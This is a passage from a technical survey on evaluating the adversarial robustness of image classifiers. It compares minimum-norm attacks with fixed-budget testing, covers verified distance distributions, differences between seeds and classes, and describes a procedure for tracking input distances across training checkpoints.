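Scionis and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of ε matters. They ranked the networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement may be unimportant. Near ε = 0 the order is close to that of ordinary accuracy, and at very large budgets every network's robust accuracy is near zero, so tiny differences decide the order.

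Other reversals are harder to dismiss. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 71.1% at the usual ε of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms together. At large enough ε, the second network has the higher robust accuracy. The ranking of two ImageNet networks under ℓ∞ reverses in the same way.

### A score for the whole curve

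Scionis and colleagues propose the defense optimality index to rank networks without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest estimated distance that any network in the comparison achieves. They call the curve formed by these distances the defense frontier, and it represents a hypothetical best network. A network's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

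For the invented networks A and B, the largest distances for the five inputs, in the order listed, are 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6, which average 4.8. A scores 3/4.8 = 0.63 and B scores 4/4.8 = 0.83. Since the area under a curve is the mean distance, the index always ranks networks by mean distance, so B ranks above A despite having two fragile inputs. Adding a more robust network to the comparison lowers the other scores but doesn't change their order.

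The index is more useful for comparing the same network under different norms. These are the scores of five CIFAR-10 networks, as percentages, with the labels that Scionis and colleagues gave them.

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 36.3 | 28.0 | 59.5 | 83.7 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
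| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

C6 has the highest score of all 20 networks under ℓ∞ but is in the bottom half under the other three norms. Training against several norms doesn't guarantee a high rank under every norm, since C9 was trained this way and ranks only 15th under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three networks were near the top under every norm.

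C6 also shows that a leaderboard and the index can rank networks differently. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 66.5%, below C19's 67.8%, but its index is four points higher. This is possible only if the two curves cross. Which network is better depends on whether changes larger than 8/255 matter.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new network with an established one. One first runs the 4,000-pass ensemble on the new network. If its curve is already below the established network's 12,000-pass curve at every ε, one can reject the new network, because more passes can only lower its curve further. C9 would fail this test against C6 under ℓ∞. However, both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack could also lower the established network's curve, so the test is safe only when the gap is larger than the likely error.

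### Where a fixed budget is the better choice

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker can make, such as any ℓ∞ perturbation up to ε = 8/255. A claim about that threat model depends only on robust accuracy at 8/255, so an image whose prediction flips at 3/255 counts the same as one whose prediction flips at 5/255. The choice of ε still needs a reason. Croce and colleagues use values from earlier research, which should be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, but Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for many of the common values.

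A fixed-budget test can also stop working on an image at the first success, whereas a minimum-norm attack has to continue because a smaller perturbation may exist. On the held-out networks under ℓ∞, AutoAttack took an average of between 192 and 6,691 passes per image, with the lowest average on a network with zero robust accuracy. Judging by these figures, an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes, so the average rises almost in proportion to robust accuracy. Fixed-budget testing loses this advantage when measuring a whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, since ten AutoAttack runs can easily take more passes than one large ensemble. Skipping images that already flipped at a smaller ε would reduce the difference.

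An attack built for one ε does not always find more adversarial examples at that ε than a minimum-norm attack does. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two pretrained ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of the images for one network and PGD on 61.7%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, FMN led by about four percentage points on that network and tied on the other. The ℓ∞ comparison may be unfair to PGD, though, because the smallest step size they tried was 0.001. If this is an absolute value, every step was larger than the budget.

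Adversarial training is another task for fixed budgets. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the version based on robust optimisation as a problem in two layers:

choose the weights that minimise the sum over training images of max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner problem is to find the input with the highest loss within the budget, and an example on the decision boundary is rarely that input. In the linear classifier from the first section, the score at (3, 2) is 12 and the ℓ2 distance is 2.4. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at score f is ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so on the boundary it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Within a budget of 4, an attack can lower the score to 12 − 20 = −8, where the loss is 8.0, more than ten times as high. If an image's distance exceeds ε, its minimum-norm example lies outside the budget. Other training methods, such as MMA training, do use distances.

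### Confidence and transfer to other networks

Attackers often have no access to the network they want to fool. They can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the adversarial examples also fool the target, which researchers call transfer. An example just across the substitute's boundary is a poor candidate because the target's boundary is unlikely to be in the same place. Suppose the substitute's boundary is at distance 2.4 in some direction and the target's is at 2.6. A perturbation of size 2.45 in that direction fools only the substitute, while one of size 4 can fool both.

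Biggio and Roli therefore call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They consider minimum-distance examples suited to studying how sensitive a network is. To test security, they recommend maximum-confidence attacks, which make the wrong class win by as much as possible within a budget, repeated at increasing budgets. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) makes the same choice, citing earlier evidence that high-confidence examples transfer better. Its analysis also relates transfer to the size of the target's gradients, how closely the substitute's gradients align with them, and how much the substitute's loss varies.

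Testing with only small perturbations can also make a defence look better than it is. Biggio and Roli describe a robot-vision classifier for 28 kinds of object that rejects any input too far from its training data. The rejection rule worked only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the network's internal features for a manipulated image became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like that class. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes could miss this failure.

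The full set of minimum distances gives robust accuracy at every ε, so another of Biggio and Roli's objections is weaker. They argue that minimum-distance examples can only provide guarantees about an average perturbation size, whereas testing at each ε shows how far performance can drop. This is true of a report that gives only the mean distance. Both later worked on FMN with Pintor and colleagues, who call minimum-norm attacks better suited to evaluating robustness because they give accuracy at every ε. The two positions are compatible, since the distances are measured on a network the evaluator can fully access, while transfer concerns a network the attacker cannot inspect.

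A minimum-norm attack can first estimate each image's distance, and AutoAttack can then run at the chosen ε on only the images whose estimated distance exceeds ε. Each success lowers both the robust accuracy and that image's estimated distance. This second step is especially worthwhile under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack found some adversarial examples that the ensembles missed.

| Purpose | Attack | What to report or use | Main risk |
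|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a threat model | A verifier at the stated ε; if that is too slow, AutoAttack | The proven share of robust inputs, or robust accuracy under attack | An attack can disprove robustness but never certify it |
| Comparing networks | The same minimum-norm ensemble on the same images, plus AutoAttack at any ε of special interest | Whole curves, and the budgets at which they cross | A single ε, norm or mean can reverse the ranking |
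| Finding fragile inputs | A minimum-norm attack on every input | Each input's distance, sorted from the smallest | A failed search makes a fragile input look robust |
| Adversarial training | PGD at the training ε | The highest-loss example found for each image | Examples on the boundary have too low a loss |
| Testing transfer | A maximum-confidence attack on a substitute network | The success rate on the target at several budgets | Failure may only mean that the substitute was a poor match |

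## Reading the distribution of distances in a trained network

The simplest summary of a network's distances is the mean, but it can rise while the most fragile inputs stay as fragile as before.

### What to report besides the mean

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured ℓ∞ distances on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. On training images, the mean distance was 0.073 for a network called relu_4_1024 and 0.042 for one called net. Despite its higher mean, relu_4_1024 was robust on only 93% of the images it classified correctly at ε = 0.012, compared with 100% for net. At ε = 0.04, the shares were 66% for relu_4_1024 and 49% for net.

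A report on a network's distances should therefore also include:

- The median. Half of the inputs lie above it and half below, however large the largest distances are.
- A low percentile, such as the 5th. Small perturbations affect the most fragile inputs first, and neither the mean nor the median shows how fragile these are.
- The shares of misclassified and censored inputs. Some researchers give misclassified inputs a distance of zero and others leave them out, which changes every other figure. If many inputs are censored, the upper part of the distribution is unknown.
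- A plot of the share of inputs against distance on a log scale. Distances on one network can differ by a factor of 100, and a linear axis squeezes the fragile inputs into a narrow strip. On a log axis, doubling every distance shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. Zero has no place on such an axis, so the misclassified share needs its own number.
- Results by class. One class can be much more fragile than the rest, and some mistakes cost more than others.

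A low percentile depends on only a few inputs, so it needs a confidence interval. The comparison at ε = 0.012 used about 100 images per network. With 1,000 images, *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) found robust shares of 94.8% for net and 93.9% for relu_4_1024, so most of net's lead disappeared.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose comparing networks by a low percentile of the distances, usually the 5th, and give two ways to compute its confidence interval. The first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the distances and uses the binomial distribution to choose which two mark the ends of the interval. With 100 distances and 95% confidence, these are the 2nd smallest and the 11th smallest. The second method assumes that the distances are log-normal,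 meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. It uses all the distances to estimate the percentile, which usually gives a narrower interval.

They tested both methods on three digit networks, drawing 1,000 samples of each size, with sizes ranging from 10 to 850 distances. To tell reliably which of two networks had the higher 5th percentile, the log-normal method needed about 100 distances and the assumption-free method at least 200. With fewer than 20, the assumption-free method often rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust. This is to be expected, because even a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no distance below the true 5th percentile.

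Kielhöfer and colleagues suggest adding inputs until the two intervals no longer overlap. Deciding in advance how often to check is safer, because every check is another chance for the intervals to separate by luck.

### Verified distances for 12 digit networks

Bosman and colleagues searched over ε with a complete verifier, so each of their distances is a proven lower bound. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks that researchers often use to test verifiers, with standard training and test accuracies between 75.7% and 99.6%. For each network, they kept the images it classified correctly from the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. Because the true and predicted labels match for these images, the distance is the same for either label.

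The search covers 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Ordinary bisection can lose an hour on a single query that reaches the time limit, so they adapted a search that runs k queries at once:

1. Divide the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts and start a query at each dividing point.
2. If a query proves that the label is safe at some ε, cancel all queries at smaller values. If it finds an adversarial example, cancel all queries at larger values.
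3. If another query is still running, use the free processor to test a new ε in the range that remains.
4. Stop when the largest safe ε and the smallest ε with an adversarial example are neighbours on the grid, or when the verifier cannot settle the values between them. Report the largest safe ε.

For example, with k = 2 and an interval from 0 to 0.3, the search tests 0.1 and 0.2 together. If it finds an adversarial example at 0.1, the query at 0.2 is unnecessary.

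| Queries at once (k) | Mean number of queries per image | Mean processor time | Mean waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

All five settings gave the same distances. Bosman and colleagues chose k = 2, which cut the waiting time by 31% but used 25% more processor time. Running more queries at once also leaves less memory for each, which may be why running 16 took longer than running eight. In 61 of the 2,301 searches, a time-out or another error left some values of ε unsettled. In the others, the minimum distance is known to within 0.002.

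An image's distance on one network was only loosely related to its distance on another. For each pair of networks, Bosman and colleagues computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both networks rank the images' robustness in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on test images (range 0.13 to 0.72). Networks of similar design tended to agree more. A list of one network's fragile inputs is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both networks do the same task.

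### What a log-normal fit implies

Bosman and colleagues found that the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of distances below each ε with the share the fitted distribution predicts. The test rejects the fit if the largest gap is bigger than chance would likely produce.

If the log-normal fit holds, the mean μ and standard deviation s of the logarithms of the distances describe the whole distribution. The median distance is e^μ, the mean distance is e^(μ + s²/2), and the 5th percentile is e^(μ − 1.645s). For example, a nine-layer network had a mean distance of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on training images. A log-normal curve with these values has s ≈ 0.50, a median of 0.064 and a 5th percentile of 0.028. The mean is above the median because a few inputs have very large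 distances.

Bosman and colleagues leave the cause of the shape open. They suggest that the shape may be connected with gradients, since earlier research found that the gradients of networks with standard training are nearly log-normal.

A distribution can pass the test and still be wrong. With 100 inputs and the usual 5% level, the test rejects only if the two curves are about 14 percentage points apart somewhere, so a moderately wrong shape can pass. Passing is even easier if the curve's two parameters were estimated from the same distances. With 400 inputs, a gap of about seven points is enough to reject. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 other training images on five of the networks, the log-normal distribution no longer passed. They attributed this to the test being too strict for large samples and for values on a grid, but even if they are right, the log-normal distribution is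 only an approximation.

The approximation is poor for the most fragile inputs. For the nine-layer network, the fitted curve implies that each image has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a distance below 0.005, yet the lowest verified distance among its 95 training images was 0.003. A time-out could have lowered this value, but eight of the 12 networks had at least one training image at 0.005 or less. The test is largely insensitive to such images because a single image in 100 moves the curve by only one percentage point. With a few hundred distances, it is therefore better to read low percentiles from the data than from a fitted curve.

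Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images on any network, but the same caution applies. With about 100 images of each kind, the test can detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. The mean distance was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. Every network was tested on the same images, so this pattern could be due to which images were used. But in the larger samples of Bosman, Münz and colleagues, the difference was significant for one of three networks. Training images give a good first impression of the distribution, but they can't replace test images.

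### Adversarially trained and convolutional networks

Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks that they or others had trained adversarially. The table shows three networks that classify digits. One, convMedG, is convolutional. The other two are fully connected, and their training budget was 0.2 with FGSM and 0.3 with PGD. In "unsettled searches", time-outs or errors left a gap between the largest safe ε and the smallest ε with an adversarial example.

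| Network | Training | Mean verified distance, training images | Unsettled searches, test images | Mean gap, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Standard | 0.030 | 5% | 0.002 |
| nn | FGSM | 0.188 | 31% | 0.003 |
| nn | PGD | 0.270 | 35% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | Standard | 0.073 | 19% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM | 0.244 | 36% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 0.290 | 31% | 0.003 |
| convMedG | Standard | 0.127 | 78% | 0.016 |
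| convMedG | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.135 | 99% | 0.053 |
| convMedG | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.279 | 100% | 0.036 |

On the fully connected networks, adversarial training increased distances across the whole distribution, and the gaps are far too small to explain the change. Comparing PGD with FGSM training is harder because the means leave out misclassified images. On test images, relu_4_1024 had a mean distance of 0.290 after PGD training and 0.223 after FGSM training, but it classified only 77 of the 100 images correctly after PGD training, compared with all 100 after FGSM training. If misclassified images count as zero, the mean is 0.22 for both.

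Adversarial training also changed the shape of the distribution. On these two networks, the test rejected a log-normal distribution in seven of eight cases, so the log-normal interval of Kielhöfer and colleagues is unreliable there. The pattern was the opposite for a fully connected network trained on traffic signs (the GTSRB data set), where the distances fit a log-normal distribution only after adversarial training. However, about two-thirds of the searches on the adversarially trained versions of that network were unsettled, so the true shape is uncertain.

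On convolutional networks, the verifier often could not determine the distance precisely. For convMedG with PGD training at 0.1, the mean lower bound on test images was 0.133 and the mean gap to the upper bound was 0.053, so the mean minimum distance lies between 0.133 and 0.186. With standard training, the lower bound was 0.127 and the gap was 0.016, which gives a range of 0.127 to 0.143. Because the two ranges overlap, these figures don't show whether training at 0.1 helped.

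Larger images made the problem worse. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the test images after standard training and 62% after PGD training. On the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the proven lower bound was generally zero. Bosman and colleagues left these networks out of their further analysis. Researchers have to rely on attacks for networks of this size, and no one has verified whether the distances follow the same kind of distribution.

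### Differences between classes

A network can be equally accurate on two classes and still be much easier to fool on one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) treats such disparities as a question of fairness. Earlier studies compared classes by running attacks at a fixed ε.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues instead compared verified distances across digits on three of the 12 networks that classify digits, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. According to the p-values in their appendix, the distances on test images differed significantly for 36 of the 45 pairs of digits on relu_4_1024, 33 on net and 38 on a third network. Chance alone would produce about two significant pairs per network. The differences also depended on the network, so one network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit.

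The distribution of distances for the digit 8 leaves out 17 of the 100 test images because relu_4_1024 misclassified them. A fair comparison between classes includes these images with a distance of zero.

One can also measure the distance to one particular wrong label. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others, such as reading a speed limit of 130 as a stop sign rather than as 120. For images of a 9, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distance often depended significantly on the target digit. The distances from 9 to 6 seemed to form three clusters, which they could not explain. The study covers only three small networks with standard training, and one starting digit for the targeted distances.

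### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can still differ in robustness, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights. A random seed fixes these choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used a verifier, limited to five minutes per image, to count how many of 100 test images were provably robust at a given ℓ∞ budget.

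The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten networks was 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, on average 54.3% of the images were provably robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars varied less, with a standard deviation of at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that report better certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

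The choice of ε makes the variation in the digit networks look larger than it is. The mean share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A 29-point difference between two networks therefore corresponds to a difference in distance of only about 0.001, roughly 14% of the budget. A slight change in all the distances can greatly change the share at one ε, which is another reason to report distances.

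An image counts as robust only if the verifier finishes its proof within five minutes, so some networks may have scored low because they were harder to verify rather than less robust. Measuring distances with an attack would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Le and Cao did not do this.

The 100 images were split into halves to check whether a network's lead carried over to other images. On digits, the shares in the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher, so the differences between networks were real and stable. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one budget, so much of the apparent difference between networks there probably came from the choice of images. A comparison of training methods should therefore use several seeds for each method and report the spread across seeds.

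### Do longer distances predict better generalisation?

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, theory links a large distance between the training points and the boundary to good performance on new data. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested whether distances in input space also predict the performance of neural networks.

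Earlier successes used other distances. Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured the distance to the boundary from a network's internal representations of its training images, estimating it with the one-step linear formula. They then used linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from a summary of the distribution of these distances.

Mouton and colleagues used a public benchmark of 550 trained networks across eight tasks. All had almost zero training loss, so ranking them by generalisation gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. For each network, they averaged the ℓ2 distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. For most tasks, ordinary input distances did not predict test accuracy. DeepFool estimates these distances more accurately than the one-step formula, but its predictions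 were worse.

Their explanation is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In digit images, for instance, the border pixels are black in all the training data. Altering them can change the network's label, but no test image will differ from the training images in this way.

They therefore measured distance only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, known as principal components. If these directions are the rows of a matrix P, the one-step estimate for two classes becomes

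constrained distance ≈ m(x) / ‖P∇m(x)‖₂.

In the linear classifier from the first section, the score at (3, 2) is 12, the gradient is (3, 4) and the ℓ2 distance is 12/5 = 2.4. If the data vary only along the first axis, the distance constrained to that axis is 12/3 = 4. For networks, Mouton and colleagues repeated this constrained step iteratively, as DeepFool does. They used three to eight directions, depending on the data set, and needed one or two minutes per network.

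Constrained distances generally predicted test accuracy better than distances from either the input or the internal representations. Mouton and colleagues set up the method without using four of the eight tasks, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result. But the result concerns rankings within groups of similar networks, and it doesn't show that increasing a network's distances would improve its accuracy. PGD adversarial training, for example, increased the distances of relu_4_1024 but lowered its test accuracy from 94% to 78%. The later *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also uses constrained distances. Constrained distances can't be used to measure robustness, because an attacker can change the image in any direction.

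### Mislabelled training images

We have a simple reason to expect short minimum distances at mislabelled training images. If a network gives different labels to two images a distance D apart, their minimum distances add up to at most D. Otherwise, some point on the straight line between the images would lie within the minimum distance of both and would need to have both labels.

Suppose someone has labelled a 3 as an 8 and the network has learned this label. If a correctly labelled 3 lies 4 units away and its own distance to the nearest adversarial example is 1.5, then the mislabelled image's distance to its nearest adversarial example is at most 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Mislabelled images tend to have close neighbours with another label, so this limit is often tighter for them than for other images. It is weak for an image with heavy random noise, which usually lies far from all others.

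A short distance can mean that a training image is mislabeled, but it can also mean that the image is ambiguous or that the whole network is fragile. In a network with standard training, most distances are much shorter than the gaps between images of different classes, so the limit set by a nearby image with a different label may make no difference. Sorting training images by distance can suggest which labels to check by hand, but it can't identify the wrong ones.

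### Finding fragile decisions from the logit margin

Measuring a distance takes hundreds of passes through the network, which is too slow for a system that must decide immediately whether to trust a prediction. The logit margin is a faster substitute on most robust networks, as described in the first section. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if logit margin and distance rank its inputs in the same order.

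The last layer of a network is linear, which helps to explain the connection between the logit margin and an input's distance from the boundary. If the classes' weight vectors are all equally far from each other, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary in the space of the last layer's inputs. A margin-consistent network keeps the order of distances when it maps images into that space. Limiting how fast the scores can change keeps the logit margin small near the boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that the order is kept, because an input far from the boundary can still have a small margin.

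Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distances by running FAB without a limit on the perturbation's size. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 to the share of correctly classified inputs whose distance was above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 on CIFAR-100 networks.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all input pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The highest correlation, 0.86, means that the logit margin ordered about 93% of pairs correctly.

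On networks with a high correlation, a cut-off on the logit margin separated inputs with distances up to 8/255 from the rest very well. On two CIFAR-10 networks with a weaker correlation, a cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the fragile inputs also flagged a large share of the robust ones. One network came from Ding and colleagues and the other from Xu and colleagues (2023), both trained with methods meant to increase input distances. Margin consistency is therefore worth checking before using the logit margin on such networks, although two cases are not enough to show that the training methods caused the weaker correlation. For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained another model to predict a substitute margin from the last layer's inputs, and this margin correlated better with distance.

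Margin consistency can also reduce the computation needed to evaluate robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues report that attacking a small part of the test set is enough to closely estimate a margin-consistent network's robust accuracy.

The method is of little use for networks with standard training, because nearly all their inputs are fragile at 8/255 and there are few robust ones to separate from them. It also does not detect attacks. A low logit margin identifies unperturbed inputs that would be easy to attack, but an image produced by a maximum-confidence attack has a large margin for the wrong class.

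## Measuring the same inputs at successive checkpoints

To find out when in training an input's distance became short or long, one can save copies of the network along the way (checkpoints) and measure the same inputs on each. The closest published precedent is an experiment by Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on 1,000 randomly picked images from the training and test sets and plotted the average distance. They don't say whether they used the same images after every epoch.

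The procedure below adds a fixed set of inputs and several checks. Additions without a named source are based on the known errors of attacks, not on a published protocol.

### The procedure

1. Before training, fix a panel of inputs, such as 500 training images and 500 test images with equal numbers from each class. Leave out the random crops and flips used in training, so that every checkpoint receives the same pixels.
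2. Choose the checkpoints, with more of them early in training.
3. Fix the norm, the attack, the number of steps and restarts, and the random seeds. Decide whether to measure distance against the true or the predicted label.
4. Measure every input at every checkpoint, with the network in evaluation mode.
5. For each measurement, store the distance, the label that the perturbed input received, whether the network classified the original input correctly, and the perturbation itself.
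6. Compare each input with itself at other checkpoints before computing any averages.

In the experiments of Mickisch and colleagues, the average distance jumped during the first epoch and then began to fall, so checkpoints at epochs 0 and 10 alone would miss the peak. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026), a paper on adversarial training with unbalanced classes, argues that successive copies of a network are far apart early in training and closer together as it converges. For a run of 100 epochs that lowers the learning rate after epochs 50 and 75, a reasonable choice is to measure at epochs 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 52, 65, 75, 77 and 100. Saving extra copies takes only disk space, and one can measure them later if the distances change sharply between two measured checkpoints.

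Scionis and colleagues used seed 42 for the first run of each attack and seeds 43 to 47 for restarts, and recorded the distance after every 10 passes through the network. Such a record shows, without extra computation, whether the attack converges equally well at every checkpoint. If the median distance falls by 1% between steps 50 and 100 at an early checkpoint and by 8% at a late one, the late estimates are probably less accurate.

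A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 values and takes up about 12 kilobytes, so storing one for each of 1,000 inputs at 20 checkpoints takes about 250 megabytes. The network's label for each perturbed input is also worth storing, because a change from "truck" to "ship" between checkpoints suggests that the nearest boundary now belongs to another class.

### What it costs

With 1,000 inputs, 20 checkpoints and 100 attack steps of two passes each, the total is

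1,000 × 20 × 100 × 2 = 4 million passes.

Standard training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 100,000 passes per epoch, so the measurement takes about as much compute as 40 epochs. Adversarial training with 10-step PGD takes about 22 passes per image instead of two, so the same measurement takes less compute than four epochs.

Adding one restart doubles the total to 8 million passes. FAB needs a gradient for every class, so with ten classes it takes about 11 passes per step, or 22 million in total. If this takes too much compute, it is better to measure fewer inputs than to cut steps, because too few steps bias the result upwards, while fewer inputs only make it less precise.

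### Starting from the previous checkpoint's perturbation

If the network has changed little since the previous checkpoint, the perturbation stored there is a good starting point for the next attack. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied such warm starts during adversarial training on digits and CIFAR-10. They generated adversarial examples on copies of the network from each of the three preceding epochs and tested them on the current network. All three copies scored above 0.93 on both an error-based and a loss-based measure of transfer, higher than networks trained from other seeds.

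Reusing perturbations also lets an attack build up over training, with only one new step per epoch. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps reached the same loss as a fresh run of 12 steps. On digits, 40 epochs matched a fresh run of 35 steps.

These results concern attacks with a fixed budget, but Tramèr and colleagues found supporting evidence for distances by comparing separately trained models. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary. A perturbation that just fools one model therefore needs to be only slightly longer to fool the other. Two checkpoints from the same run should usually be more alike than two separately trained models.

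A warm start adds the stored perturbation to the input and checks whether this changes the label the new checkpoint predicts. If it does, the search shortens the perturbation along its own direction. Otherwise, the search lengthens it until the label changes, or makes a fresh start if the label never does. This takes about ten forward passes and gives a valid upper bound on the minimum norm. An attack such as FMN can then continue from the rescaled perturbation.

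Suppose we use fresh starts of 100 steps at the first five checkpoints and warm starts of 30 steps at the other 15, where we also give 200 of the 1,000 inputs a fresh start. The first five checkpoints take 1 million passes, the warm starts take 1.05 million and the extra fresh starts take 0.6 million. The total is 2.65 million, about a third less than before.

Warm starts are unreliable early in training because the weights change so much. Zheng and colleagues therefore discarded their stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, but never on digit images.

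Later in training, a warm start can follow the wrong part of the boundary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that the closest boundary point can switch abruptly to a distant one, or stop existing, as the boundary moves. For example, an input might have nearby boundary points at distances 1.0 and 1.1. If the first moves out to 1.2 and the second moves in to 0.8, the minimum distance falls from 1.0 to 0.8. An attack that starts at the first point may stay near it and return 1.2, so the minimum distance would appear to rise.

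Warm starts can also create a false downward trend, because later checkpoints benefit from more earlier searches. One remedy is to try every stored perturbation at every other checkpoint and keep any that changes the label and is smaller than the recorded one. With 20 checkpoints this takes 380 forward passes per input, or 380,000 for the panel. If fresh starts on the 200 inputs still often find distances more than 5% shorter, all inputs need fresh starts.

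### False trends from changing membership

Many studies average distances over correctly classified inputs only, and this group grows as the network learns. For example, a network might at first classify 80 of a panel's 100 inputs correctly, each at distance 1.0. Later it also classifies 15 others correctly, each at distance 0.1, and the distances of the first 80 don't change. The mean over correct inputs falls to (80 × 1.0 + 15 × 0.1)/95 = 0.86, although no input has come closer to the boundary.

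| Mean over | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs correct at that checkpoint | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All 100 inputs, with misclassified ones at zero | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| The 80 inputs correct at both checkpoints | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same measurements can thus show a fall, a slight rise or no change. Mickisch and colleagues noticed this effect in their own results. They explain that newly correct images lower the correct group's average because the boundary has only just passed them. They judged from the distributions of distances that this did not account for the whole decline they measured.

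The remedy is to follow a fixed group of inputs that the network classifies correctly at every checkpoint. The tracking cannot start with the untrained network, because it classifies few inputs correctly. Xu and colleagues, who define the distance only for correctly classified inputs, left the first ten epochs out of one of their plots for this reason. One can start at the first checkpoint with reasonably high accuracy and describe the earlier ones separately.

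The always-correct group is also biased. An input drops out if its distance shrinks until the network misclassifies it, so the group loses the inputs whose robustness fell the most. The remaining inputs are also likely to be easier to classify than average. A report should therefore give the size of the group and the number of inputs that left it, and plot the newly correct inputs as a separate curve.

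### False trends from changing attack error

An attack can become less accurate as the network changes. If the minimum distance falls from 1.00 to 0.90 while the attack's overestimate grows from 5% to 30%, the estimated distance rises from 1.05 to 1.17. Robustness then appears to have risen by 11%, although it fell by 10%.

An attack's accuracy depends on the network. Scionis and colleagues tested attacks on 13 held-out networks under ℓ2. AutoAttack's optimality index ranged from 93.7 to almost 100, while that of their largest ensemble of minimum-norm attacks ranged only from 98.4 to almost 100. These were separate finished networks, so the range between checkpoints of one run could be smaller, but the result suggests that the errors of stronger attacks also vary less between networks.

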